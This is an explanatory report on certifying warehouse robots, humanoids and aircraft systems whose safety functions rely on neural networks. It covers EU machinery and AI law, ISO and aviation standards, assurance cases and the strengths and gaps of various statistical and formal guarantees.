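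The detector's 0.2 errors an hour then cause late slowing and abrupt stops, but the stop function no longer depends on the detector. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) accepts that redundancy from components without machine learning may reduce the burden of proof on the learned component. However, the scanner has to be independent. Its stop signal must not pass through the computer that runs the policy, and the policy must not be able to shrink the protective field. If the field shrinks automatically at low speed, the speed sensor also becomes part of the safety function.

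This makes the robot slower. The scanner can't distinguish a pallet from a person, so the robot has to treat every object as a person who might walk towards it.

| Free distance ahead | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 3.28 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.9 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.35 m/s |
| 0.48 m | 0 |

Under this rule, the robot could never drive up to a pallet to collect it. The manufacturer would need an exception for loading areas, with its own safety argument.

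Some hazards also lie outside the scanner's view. A scanner that measures in one plane close to the floor detects legs, but not a worker leaning down from a ladder, a beam sticking out of a shelf at head height, or the edge of the loading dock. For these hazards the manufacturer still depends on the camera and its network, unless it adds other sensors or changes the building.

### Laying out the argument

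An assurance case sets out such an argument so that an assessor can challenge each step. Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York developed AMLAS, the best-known published guidance for the parts of the case that concern machine learning. It has six stages: defining the learned component's role in the system's safety, deriving its requirements, and justifying the data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template that links claims to evidence, context and explicit assumptions. AMLAS requires at least one verification activity per safety requirement and calls for the verification data to be kept from the development team.

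Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through the example of a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs. They start with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, set for instance by comparison with a careful human driver. They divide this by the number of stop signs along that distance to get the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. From that probability, the camera's frame rate and the way the car combines successive images, they derive the requirement that the network correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it.

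The last step is the most fragile, because a network could meet the 95% requirement per image and still miss one sign in twenty completely, for example because a branch covers it. The requirement therefore also needs a limit per sign. Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) warn in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* that traditional ways of writing safety requirements may not suit machine learning, and Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise metrics as an open question.

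AMLAS is also limited mainly to supervised learning for perception and prediction, which suits the warehouse robot's detector. Paterson and colleagues do not focus on generative models such as large language models, so a manufacturer of a VLA-controlled robot would have to adapt the templates considerably.

For the warehouse robot, the top claim might be that it doesn't drive into people in two named halls. The case below it could look like this:

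| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner, safety controller and brakes fail dangerously less than once in a million hours | Failure data for the components; tests with deliberate faults | Maintenance on schedule |
| The protective field is long enough | The calculation above; braking tests with full load on the worst floor | Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s |
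| The scanner can detect every person in the robot's path, with listed exceptions | Hazard analysis; inspection of both halls | The list of exceptions is complete |
| The camera and network cover the exceptions | AMLAS case for the detector; calibration on 999 encounters | New encounters resemble the recorded ones |
| The assumptions stay true in operation | Monitors, brake tests, a new assessment after changes | Staff report changes to the halls |

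The fourth claim is the weakest. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is an exception, such as the worker on the ladder, and the network fails in 1% of these. It would then fail 0.0002 times an hour, which is 200 times the limit for performance level d. AMLAS can't fix this, because its template assumes that the system's safety process has given the learned component the right requirements. If that process gives the network a task that needs performance level d, even a flawless AMLAS case will show only how far the network falls short. The practical remedy is to shorten the list of exceptions, for example by mounting a second scanner at chest height and closing an aisle to robots while anyone works on a ladder there.

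## What current rules and standards ask of robots that use machine learning

A manufacturer that wants to use a camera and a neural network to cover the gaps in a laser scanner's view has to justify this under machinery law. In the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The new regulation applies to most robots, but not to cars, aircraft, military and police machines, or machines built for temporary use in research laboratories.

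### When an outside assessor has to take part

For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment alone. The Regulation lists the exceptions in an annex with two parts. For products in Part A, the manufacturer always needs a notified body, an assessor authorised by a member state. For products in Part B, it needs one unless it has built the product to harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

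Two entries in Part A concern "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". One covers safety components sold separately, including software, and the other covers systems built into a machine. The manufacturer can choose to have the notified body examine the design and certify it as a type, approve and monitor the manufacturer's whole quality system, or examine each machine individually.

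The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) advise notified bodies to assess only the embedded system, not the complete machine it is built into. For the warehouse robot, a notified body would examine the person detector and leave the wheels and the load platform to the manufacturer. It could then be unclear which assessment covers problems that arise between parts, such as a detection that reaches the brakes a tenth of a second late.

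A robot that uses a bought-in laser scanner to stop for people avoids Part A. The scanner belongs to Part B because it is a device for detecting people, so the scanner's maker does not need a notified body if suitable standards exist. The robot itself is in neither part. Taking the network out of the safety function therefore simplifies both the legal procedure and the safety argument.

### The meaning of "self-evolving"

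The Regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving", and the term is hard to apply to the networks that robots use. The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that most models adjust their parameters during training and keep them fixed once deployed. On a literal reading, the behaviour of such a model no longer evolves, so a person detector with fixed parameters wouldn't fall under Part A.

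Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* favours a broader reading based on what a system is capable of, so that even a pre-trained model may count as self-evolving if it shows adaptive behaviour in operation. The criteria for Part A give this reading some support, because they include uncertainty in existing risk assessment methods for new technologies. That uncertainty also exists for a frozen network, and a detector that misses crouching workers is equally dangerous whether or not it continues to learn.

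The dispute may matter less for detectors sold as separate devices. They belong to Part B anyway, and as long as no harmonised standard covers the learned part, the maker needs a notified body under either reading. The dispute matters more for a network that the robot's manufacturer builds in.

The European Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation that could help settle the question, but it won't be binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page last updated on 11 November 2026, the Commission's expert group had approved four chapters, including one on cybersecurity. The editorial group had not yet fully approved the text on AI safety functions, so manufacturers had no official interpretation two months before the law was due to apply.

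### What the Machinery Regulation requires of the robot

The requirements touch on all four properties, though on performance only in general terms.

The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that may arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way. The control system must keep a self-evolving machine within its "defined task and movement space". Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could create a hazard. A robot may therefore learn to take better routes, but not to pass closer to people.

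Under the robustness requirement, control systems must withstand intended and unintended external influences, including foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a hazard. This could cover both low sun and a printed attack pattern, but the requirement doesn't specify how strong a disturbance the robot has to withstand.

Transparency gets the most concrete rules:

- The machine must keep records of safety-related decisions for one year if its behaviour is self-evolving and software performs the safety function.
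- It must keep a log of interventions and of new versions of the safety software for five years.
- Where relevant, it must tell operators in a comprehensible way what it is going to do and why.
- The manufacturer must give authorities the source code or programming logic of safety software if they need it to check compliance.
- For autonomous machines whose sensors control safety-related operations, the technical file must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations, its data, and how the manufacturer tested it.

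These rules have limits. The records serve only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so this provision does not give an injured worker access to them. A neural network's source code reveals little without its weights. The rules require an explanation of "why" but do not require a test of whether the stated reason caused the action, and the experiments with written reasoning showed that this is a real problem.

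The Regulation requires machines to be fit for their function but sets no success rate for that function and no error rate for safety functions. One provision requires that errors in the control logic not lead to hazardous situations. No camera-based person detector could meet this requirement if it were taken literally. But where the state of the art can't fully achieve an objective, the same annex requires only that the manufacturer come as close to it as possible, and an assessor then has to judge whether the result is close enough.

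Manufacturers would normally look to harmonised standards to answer that question. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) describe a review of about 670 existing standards for use under the new law. Where these standards don't cover new requirements, such as those on AI, the Commission plans to list them with restrictions. A manufacturer with a valid certificate under the old directive can obtain a supplementary certificate for AI, cybersecurity or both, instead of repeating the whole examination.

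### The AI Act and its amendment of July 2026

Until this summer, robots with AI safety functions were due to come under a second law, the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include certain safety components of products. Developers of these systems have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep documentation and logs, inform users, make human oversight possible, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act thus addresses safety, robustness, performance and transparency, but developers choose and declare their own accuracy figures.

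The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, moved machinery to a group of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly. The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. It must do this through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament and the member states can block. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

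The AI Act still applies directly to AI embedded in other regulated products, such as medical devices. Its high-risk rules start applying to that AI on the same day. Linklaters' *Omnibus Agreement* (2026) gives the previous date as August 2027.

The amendment also redefines "safety component" to mean a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. The preamble lets the provider define the intended purpose and excludes systems meant solely for user assistance, automation or convenience. A manufacturer might therefore market a braking function as driver assistance to avoid the definition. The function should still qualify under the second half of the definition if people rely on it and its failure would put them in danger.

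As enacted in 2024, the AI Act treats a safety component as high-risk only if the product must also undergo third-party assessment. If "self-evolving" excludes frozen networks, many robots could therefore be exempt from both notified-body assessment and the AI requirements due in 2028.

### Double assessment or a gap in protection

Industry groups had argued that two laws meant doing the same work twice. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that the change saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. In Plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, Hartmut Rauen of the German machinery association VDMA warns of "burdensome double regulation". But during the negotiations, VDMA recommended keeping the original rules if lawmakers could agree only on a halfway solution, which might create even more confusion.

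Duplication is a weaker objection to the assessment itself than to the paperwork. The AI Act already allowed companies to combine its risk and quality management with their existing systems. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery had also concluded that a machinery assessor could check the AI requirements without becoming a full notified body under the AI Act, so one assessor could have handled both. Companies may also face some of the saved costs again in 2028, because the delegated acts have to provide a consistent level of protection.

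Critics are mainly concerned about the time until then. Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift truck whose AI brake fails to recognise a worker, with no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They object that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's obligations on matters such as data governance and bias. Manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that a standard can't create protection that the law doesn't guarantee. Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that the consumer organisation BEUC also saw "dangerous loopholes".

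Some of this gap would exist even without the move. The high-risk rules wouldn't have applied to machines before August 2027, and the extra year also applies to medical devices and other products. The Machinery Regulation will require decision records from January 2027, at least for forklifts whose safety software counts as self-evolving. The move makes a difference if the Commission is late, because robots will face no new requirements until the Commission has written them, whereas the AI Act's requirements for medical devices will take effect automatically in August 2028. Nobody yet knows how strict the requirements for robots will be, which is a problem for manufacturers who are now designing robots for sale in 2028.

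In the meantime, Ahmadi and Haas (2026) advise manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, to take the latest science and technology into account. For a learned detector, that could reasonably include the calibration and robustness tests described earlier, even though they are not named in any law.

### Three uses of AI in functional safety

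The most direct attempt to connect neural networks with functional safety is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024. It distinguishes three ways of using AI, all of which could occur in the warehouse robot:

| Use of AI | Example | What needs justification |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a safety function | The network detects a person and triggers the brakes | The network itself |
| In equipment guarded by a non-AI safety function | A learned policy drives, and a scanner can stop the robot | The scanner, the brakes and their independence from the policy |
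| As a tool for designing a safety function | An AI model writes the code of the brake controller | The resulting code and the checks on it |

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can assess Class I with existing functional safety standards, and Class II by supplementing those standards with additional methods. For Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. A small network with a complete formal proof might come close to Class I, whereas a large VLA with sole control of braking looks like Class III.

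This classification is useful because the same model can be acceptable in one role and unacceptable in another. However, a technical report contains information rather than requirements, so a manufacturer can't comply with it as it can with ISO 13849. The report discusses robustness, transparency and ways to test networks, but sets no thresholds for passing.

ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. A technical specification can contain requirements, which would give assessors something to check against. TS 22440 was still unpublished in September 2026.

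### Industrial arms and robots that can fall over

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Part 1 applies to robot manufacturers, and Part 2 to those who install robots in a workplace. The new edition incorporates guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, adds cybersecurity requirements, and specifies more clearly how reliable each safety function must be. These reliability requirements are thresholds, usually expressed as performance levels.

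The thresholds apply whatever technology performs the function, so a learned detector that triggers the protective stop has to meet the same level as a scanner. But the standard contains no method for showing that a neural network meets that level. In practice this favours the second use in TR 5469, with a conventional safety function around a learned policy. The standard sets no success rate for the robot's task.

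ISO 10218 also doesn't fit every machine in a factory. The warehouse robot is closer to the driverless industrial trucks covered by ISO 3691-4, which requires performance level d for detecting people. Humanoids and other legged robots pose a different problem because they can fall over when an emergency stop cuts the power.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, meaning robots on legs or wheels that need working motors and sensors to stay upright. The standard had not been published as of September 2026. Until it is, the maker of a humanoid has to use general machinery standards and its own risk assessment to argue that the robot is unlikely to fall, or that nobody will be within reach if it does.

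### Aviation's rules for the learning process

Aviation has the most detailed plans for certifying learned components. Aviation authorities have long approved software partly by checking how developers produced it, with stricter checks where failure would have more serious consequences. Developers trace each piece of code back to a requirement. They can't trace a neural network this way because no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

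The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are therefore drafting a joint process standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The first edition concentrates on models that developers train on labelled examples before use and then freeze. Its publication date has slipped several times, and it hadn't appeared by September 2026. The draft replaces the link from requirement to code with a longer chain:

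1. Developers specify what the learned component must do and in which operating domain.
2. They derive requirements for the data, which must represent that domain, carry correct labels and have a documented origin. They keep the test data separate from the training data.
3. They record how they trained and selected the model, so that others can follow the decisions.
4. They verify its performance and stability on the separate data, including at the edges of the operating domain.
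5. They convert the model for the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because the conversion may change its behaviour.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed similar ideas under the name "learning assurance". Its 2024 concept paper adds requirements on explanations for pilots and on monitoring in operation. In November 2025, EASA made its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI. The EU's July amendment also obliges the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components.

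Aviation sets a numerical threshold for the system as a whole. For large aeroplanes, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be extremely improbable, which in practice means less than about once in a billion flight hours. Developers have to work out how often a network within such a system may err, much as the York researchers did with stop signs. A careful development process makes certain mistakes less likely, such as testing on training images or overlooking a kind of weather, and leaves records that an assessor can check, but it doesn't establish that the network meets the required error rate.

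Robot makers would probably benefit most from copying aviation's treatment of data. Neither the Machinery Regulation nor ISO 10218 specifies how a manufacturer should show that its recorded encounters are representative of those in a warehouse. Copying the whole aviation process would be harder, because aircraft makers build few aircraft models and change them slowly, while a robot company may retrain its policy every few weeks.

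### Which properties each text covers

The table applies to learned components. "General" means that the text requires or discusses the property without setting a level.

| Text | Safety | Robustness | Performance | Transparency | Method or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | General | General | General | Records for one and five years | No method; no error limit |
| AI Act's high-risk rules | General | General | Developer declares accuracy | Logs, documentation, user information | No method; no fixed accuracy |
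| TR 5469 | General | General | General | General | Describes methods; requires none |
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Reliability level per safety function | General | None for the task | Information for users | Threshold; no method for networks |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | Derived from the aircraft system | Verification required | Verification required | Traceable data and training | Process steps; limits come from the system |

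Thus, only the rules about whole functions or systems set fixed numbers for safety. None of these texts requires formal verification, conformal prediction or any other particular way of producing a guarantee, so manufacturers can choose their method, but two assessors could also reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

### China and the United States

China issued a draft plan for humanoid standards in August 2026. Such a plan lists the standards the country intends to write, so manufacturers can't yet test a robot against it. It may still influence designs early, because many humanoid manufacturers are Chinese.

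The United States has no general counterpart to the CE mark for robots. Its national version of ISO 10218, R15.06, is voluntary unless a contract or local rule makes it binding. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no standard specifically for robots and relies largely on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. This duty falls on the employer, such as a warehouse operator, even if only the robot's manufacturer knows how its neural network was trained. A careful buyer would therefore use the purchase contract to require test results and stated limits for the robot.

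## Using the guarantees as certification evidence, and what is missing

Since manufacturers can choose their method, an assessor may receive any kind of guarantee and has to judge how far it supports the requirement. For each method, the last column of the table lists some of the largest systems on which researchers have demonstrated it, few of which are complete robots.

| Method | Claim it can back | Evidence the assessor receives | What to check on site | Large systems shown |
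|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | A network obeys a written rule for every input in a set | Network file, rule, and ideally a proof that a separate program can check | The robot runs exactly this network; real inputs fall inside the set | Image classifier with 138 million parameters, for pixel changes only |
| Randomised smoothing | The majority answer survives every disturbance below a given size | Vote counts on noisy copies, with a confidence level | Real disturbances are that small | Vision-language models, but too slowly to steer a robot |
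| Masking against patches | The action would be nearly the same without the patch | Log of the masked comparisons for each action | Patches are no larger than assumed | π0.5 on a real arm, ten trials |
| Certifiable estimation | The reported pose is the best fit to the measurements | The numbers that prove it | Enough matches are true; the noise setting is right | 100 candidate matches, half of them false |
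| Conformal prediction | The error stays below a bound in, say, 99% of encounters | Recorded encounters, their errors and the ranking rule | New encounters resemble the recorded ones | Six interacting drones, in simulation |
| Runtime monitor | At most, say, 5% of successful runs cause a false alarm | Threshold and calibration runs | The robot does the same tasks as in calibration | A VLA on a real arm, 13 tasks |
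| Safety filter | The robot stays out of forbidden states | Barrier function, motion model and proof | The sensors report the true state; the robot moves as modelled | π0.5 on a real arm, 20 runs per task |
| Perception contract | The system stays safe despite perception errors | Error bound, reachable states and measured conformance | Estimates stay within the bound in local conditions | Simulated drone with 12 state variables |
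| Trials of the whole robot | The success or failure rate meets a limit with 95% confidence | Test plan fixed in advance, and a log of every trial | Tasks, objects and software match those in the trials | Waymo's fleet, 271 million miles |
| Recorder with replay | Engineers can reproduce a logged decision | Log, weights and software | The recorder stores exactly what the network received | Driving models, one decision at a time |

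If a proof comes with its own checker, the assessor can run the checker on the network file from the robot without trusting the manufacturer's software. A conformal bound is much harder to check, because it depends on whether the manufacturer recorded the encounters honestly and in the right places.

The assessor can test such a bound on site, at least roughly. Suppose the claim is that the bound holds in 99% of encounters, and the assessor measures 100 encounters with a reference system, which takes about five hours at 20 an hour. If the claim is true, there is less than a 2% chance that the error exceeds the bound in four or more encounters, so four would be a good reason to reject it. But if the bound holds in only 97% of encounters, there is still a 65% chance of seeing fewer than four. A site visit can therefore reveal a badly wrong calibration but will often miss a slightly wrong one.

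### Turning legal duties into tests

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems into 11 requirements and 48 sub-requirements, and assigns 66 verification activities to them. Each activity is either a control, such as reviewing a procedure or document, or a test of how the system behaves.

The activities for robustness and safety are stress tests, drift detection, deliberately introduced faults, backup components, simulated attacks, handover to a person, and a check that the model's confidence scores match its performance. A manufacturer could submit a runtime monitor as evidence for drift detection. The descriptions cover what to examine, but not what result is good enough.

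Buscemi and colleagues worked with the truck maker Scania to try the mapping on an AI system that detects cyberattacks on vehicles' internal networks. Some entries describe completed tests, such as a trial with made-up attacks. Others list what the company should do, such as making sure that the system can fall back on simpler rules. The result is an organised plan for collecting evidence, not a verdict on the system. For robots, it is only a preview, because the Commission still has to write the AI Act's requirements into machinery law.

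A Swiss project by the Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the certification company CertX went further and ran many of the tests. It analysed 38 documents, including standards, guidelines and EU legislation, and derived objectives for a certification scheme. *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, lists 139 objectives, of which 62 concern human oversight, 36 reliability and only two safety. The project also identified 95 technical methods, including formal verification, and selected 50 for trials, partly based on how much computing they require.

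In *Certification Scheme For Artificial Intelligence Based Systems*, Billeter, Brunner and colleagues applied the scheme to a hypothetical product that detects construction vehicles. They trained YOLOv5, a common object detector, using a collection of 12,963 photographs. Their goal was an average precision of over 90% across seven types of vehicle, a figure they call arbitrary. Precision is the share of reported vehicles that are really there. The network reached the goal on the validation images, which they used to decide when to stop training. On the separate test images, precision averaged only 87% across the seven types.

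They then added simulated noise, blur, fog, snow, rain, sand and dust to the images. Performance fell significantly, especially when they combined disturbances. But they had not yet set target ranges for these conditions, so nobody could say whether the network had passed this part. The project's other test case was the classification of skin lesions, so neither test case involved a robot.

Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt (2026), in *Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act*, audited a robot that cleans ventilation systems in hospitals and learned to control itself by reinforcement learning. They translated legal duties such as risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale into audit criteria for each stage of the robot's life. The audit helped with compliance and improved the system when it began early in development. However, they found existing audit methods insufficient for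 such robots, because the methods come mainly from software and supervised learning. Much of the compliance evidence for a robot trained by reinforcement learning comes from simulation, which doesn't guarantee that the robot is safe in a real duct. Responsibility was also spread over several parties, and the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation and sector-specific rules all applied.

Other attempts are further from a finished product. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) presents an audit method for AI in physical systems and demonstrates it on an invented company, Meridian Robotics, and on the documented 2023 accident of a Cruise robotaxi. In Germany, the research institute Fraunhofer IPA helped 15 companies prepare for the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Bringing AI legally compliant into practice*, a trade-press report on the project, mentions heat maps as a possible contribution to compliance. Heat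 maps carry no guarantee, so an assessor should treat them with caution.

Research on AI audits that examine how a system's parts work together is still young. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 publications on such audits. About two thirds propose an audit method instead of applying an existing one, and only four concern robots. The review also describes a requirement that aerospace audits test the whole system to check for faults of the whole system. A proof about the warehouse robot's detector alone wouldn't meet this requirement.

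### A neural network in the cockpit

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted a method for showing that a small neural network, which suggests the best cruising altitude to the pilot, complies with the existing rules. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes the case. The network is part of a cruise-level adviser from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. The evidence covers the network's design and operating domain, its training data and training process, and test results against its requirements.

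The conditions were favourable. The function has design assurance level D, the second-lowest of aviation's five levels, and the pilot can ignore the advice. The network also replaces a conventional algorithm, which needs more computing power but gives engineers a reference to compare the network against on as many inputs as they like. No such reference exists for detecting people in images, so the case provides little evidence about camera-based safety functions.

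A certificate for an AI safety camera's processor or operating system does not extend to the neural network that runs on it. A buyer who reads that such a camera is certified to SIL 2 or PL d should therefore ask which function the certificate covers, and under which conditions.

The European aviation regulator, EASA, writes general guidance first, while its US counterpart, the FAA, learns from individual applications. Both start with networks that no longer learn in operation. EASA's guidance calls for quantified bounds on how well a network generalises to new data. The FAA expects evidence on several properties, including a network's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to changed inputs, and how completely the data cover the operating domain. Conformal prediction, statistical testing and robustness verification can each supply part of this evidence.

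The FAA and EASA have come closest to agreement on components whose failure does the least harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition of the joint draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 covers only levels C and D, and that EASA won't initially accept learned components at the more critical levels A and B. They also report that the FAA's main concern about the draft is that it emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished network.

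### Inspection and certification

Several companies already sell assessments of AI in robots. *Applying Automotive AI Safety Lessons to Robotics and Automation*, from the testing company UL Solutions, describes two of the company's schemes. UL 4600 is a standard for safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety. Manufacturers can use it for certification or self-assessment, so a claim that a robot "follows UL 4600" doesn't show that an outsider has read the safety case. UL 3115 is a document for investigating the robustness, reliability, transparency and accountability of AI-based products, and UL offers certification based on it. UL Solutions lists assessments against SIL 2 and PL d as a separate service, so a buyer shouldn't take a UL 3115 certificate as evidence of a failure rate.

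NVIDIA, whose chips and software many robots use, runs an inspection laboratory for its safety system Halos. ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) reports that the US accreditation board ANAB accredited the laboratory in June under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. This was the first inspection programme for the safety of physical AI that ANAB had accredited.

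According to NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI*, the inspectors review designs and documents against NVIDIA's safety manuals, its integration requirements and the applicable standards. They give the customer checklists at the start, list the open points after each audit, and issue a report and an inspection certificate at the end. A product that passes can be called "Halos Certified", but the label covers only the product and requirements that the laboratory inspected. NVIDIA states that certification of the final product by an external agency is a separate assessment.

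NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the inspections, because the laboratory checks whether customers have correctly built NVIDIA's products into their own. A manufacturer whose robot runs on a competitor's computer can't earn the label, however safe the robot is. Other companies have ties to Halos too. *How NVIDIA is Building a Critical Safety Layer for Physical AI* (Blanchard, 2026) names Agility's humanoid Digit as the first robot to incorporate parts of Halos, and UL sells preparation for the Halos inspection. The inspections can still be useful, because they look for faults between parts that checking each part alone would miss. But a buyer should ask who will assess the finished robot, and whether that assessor earns money from its components.

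### Gaps between evidence and requirements

Neither ISO 10218 nor TR 5469 gives an accepted way to convert errors per encounter into dangerous failures per hour. In the warehouse example, counting every error beyond the detector's bound gave 0.2 failures an hour, and counting only those that matter for braking gave 0.01. An assessor's choice between these counts could decide whether a much better detector reaches PL d. Buscemi and colleagues warn of the same problem in the AI Act, where companies and countries may turn the same duties into materially different checks.

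There is also no agreed specification of what a learned detector must achieve. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) cites a review in which 96 of 255 studies that report compliance problems name the abstractness of regulations. In the Swiss trial, the developers had to choose their own target and chose one for precision, but the network's recall, the share of vehicles it found, was only 59% for mobile cranes. A person detector could likewise reach 90% precision and still miss four people in ten.

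Conventional measures of test coverage don't help either. For ordinary software, assessors check that the tests have executed every part of the code. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input activates all of a neural network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

European standards may narrow this gap. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists drafts on robustness, data quality and the evaluation of computer vision. Most of the main standards were still confidential working documents in early 2026, with completion planned for the end of the year. To be useful for the warehouse robot, they would have to lead to a numerical limit on how many people a detector may miss under stated conditions.

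Much of the evidence applies to only one version of the software, so the warehouse manufacturer would need to renew that evidence after a model update. The table shows how long this would take, using the figures from earlier examples.

| Claim about the new version | What the manufacturer has to repeat | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A small safety network obeys its rules | The proof, with the new weights | Computing time only |
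| The position error stays within its bound in 99% of encounters | 999 recorded encounters | 50 robot-hours |
| The robot succeeds in at least 95% of attempts | About 1,400 trials | Two days on one arm with automatic resets |
| The robot fails dangerously less than once in a million hours | 3 million hours without a failure | Four months with 1,000 robots |

A company that retrains its policy every few weeks would never complete the last row. Changing only the driving policy can also invalidate the detector's error bound, because people may react differently to the robot. Even a new computer may require new evidence. Under EASA's guidance, the developer has to analyse the effects of the change, and earlier certification doesn't automatically carry over. The evidence for an independent scanner and its brakes remains valid after a policy update, as long as the robot's top speed, weight and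 braking stay the same.

Davis and colleagues attribute the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, partly to control software that the manufacturer had updated and deployed without adequate review.

The evidence for a shortage of qualified assessors is indirect. Accreditation started late, and Lucaj and colleagues note that AI auditing lacks established standards and accredited certifications. Owotogbe and colleagues found no earlier systematic catalogue of requirements for frameworks that audit robustness. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the legal procedures affect the requirements that assessment bodies themselves have to meet. Assessors also need an unusual combination of skills. Yang and colleagues list functional safety certification among the requirements that have no counterpart in the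 governance of purely digital AI. An assessor has to be able to calculate a performance level, which someone who audits chatbots may never have done, and to judge whether a set of recordings is exchangeable with future ones, which someone who certifies presses may never have had to do.

Finally, assessors have no shared rule for proofs that rely on simulated cameras, like the one for the taxiing aircraft. If they accept all such proofs without question, they may approve a controller that fails in rain, but rejecting them all would rule out some of the few proofs that cover whole ranges of positions. A rule would have to specify how many real images the manufacturer must compare with generated ones. If 299 independent views all have a match, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of real views lack one. Defining a match is harder than calculating this number, because two images can look alike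 to a person and still lead the controller to different commands. It would therefore make more sense to compare the commands than the pixels.

### Proposed remedies and objections to them

The FAA favours staged approval. It starts with advisory functions and low-risk settings such as experimental or cargo aircraft, and plans to move to more critical functions as experience grows. For the warehouse robot, the first stage could be a detector that only slows the robot, while the scanner still stops it. Each time the scanner stops the robot for a person, the log would record whether the detector had reported that person.

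This evidence comes only from situations that the scanner can handle. It would not show whether the detector works for a worker leaning down from a ladder, which is the kind of case the manufacturer needs it for. To get that evidence, the manufacturer would have to set up such encounters or equip some robots with extra sensors. Staged approval also gives companies a reason to describe a function as advisory even when operators rely on it.

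The AI Act handles updates by combining an assessment before sale with monitoring afterwards and a check of whether a change counts as a "substantial modification", as *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains. This is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. A manufacturer could therefore agree with the assessor in advance which parts of the model it may retrain and which tests every new version must pass. The Swiss project has built testing software that automatically retrains and re-evaluates a model when its code or data changes.

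One objection, which Davis and colleagues point out, is that the AI Act leaves open when a company's changes to a bought-in model become significant enough to trigger legal duties. This affects any manufacturer that fine-tunes another company's VLA. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk AI agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced. Freezing the model between updates avoids that kind of drift.

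Repeated testing also makes a bad version more likely to pass. Suppose a version that fails in exactly 5% of runs, the highest rate allowed, has a 5% chance of passing the test. If a manufacturer submits 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To keep the total chance at 5%, each test may allow only a 0.25% chance of a wrong pass. That raises the number of failure-free trials per version from 59 to 117, which is still practical. The manufacturer also has to use new trials each time, because developers who see the results on a fixed set of test images will gradually fit the model to them.

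Monitoring after sale can catch problems that no test anticipated. *ARC* (2026) proposes giving robots digital credentials that an authority could suspend or revoke. It deliberately leaves open who that authority would be; candidates include private bodies, industry consortia and national regulators. The scheme is presented as a proposal for testing and comment, not as a recognised way to comply with the law.

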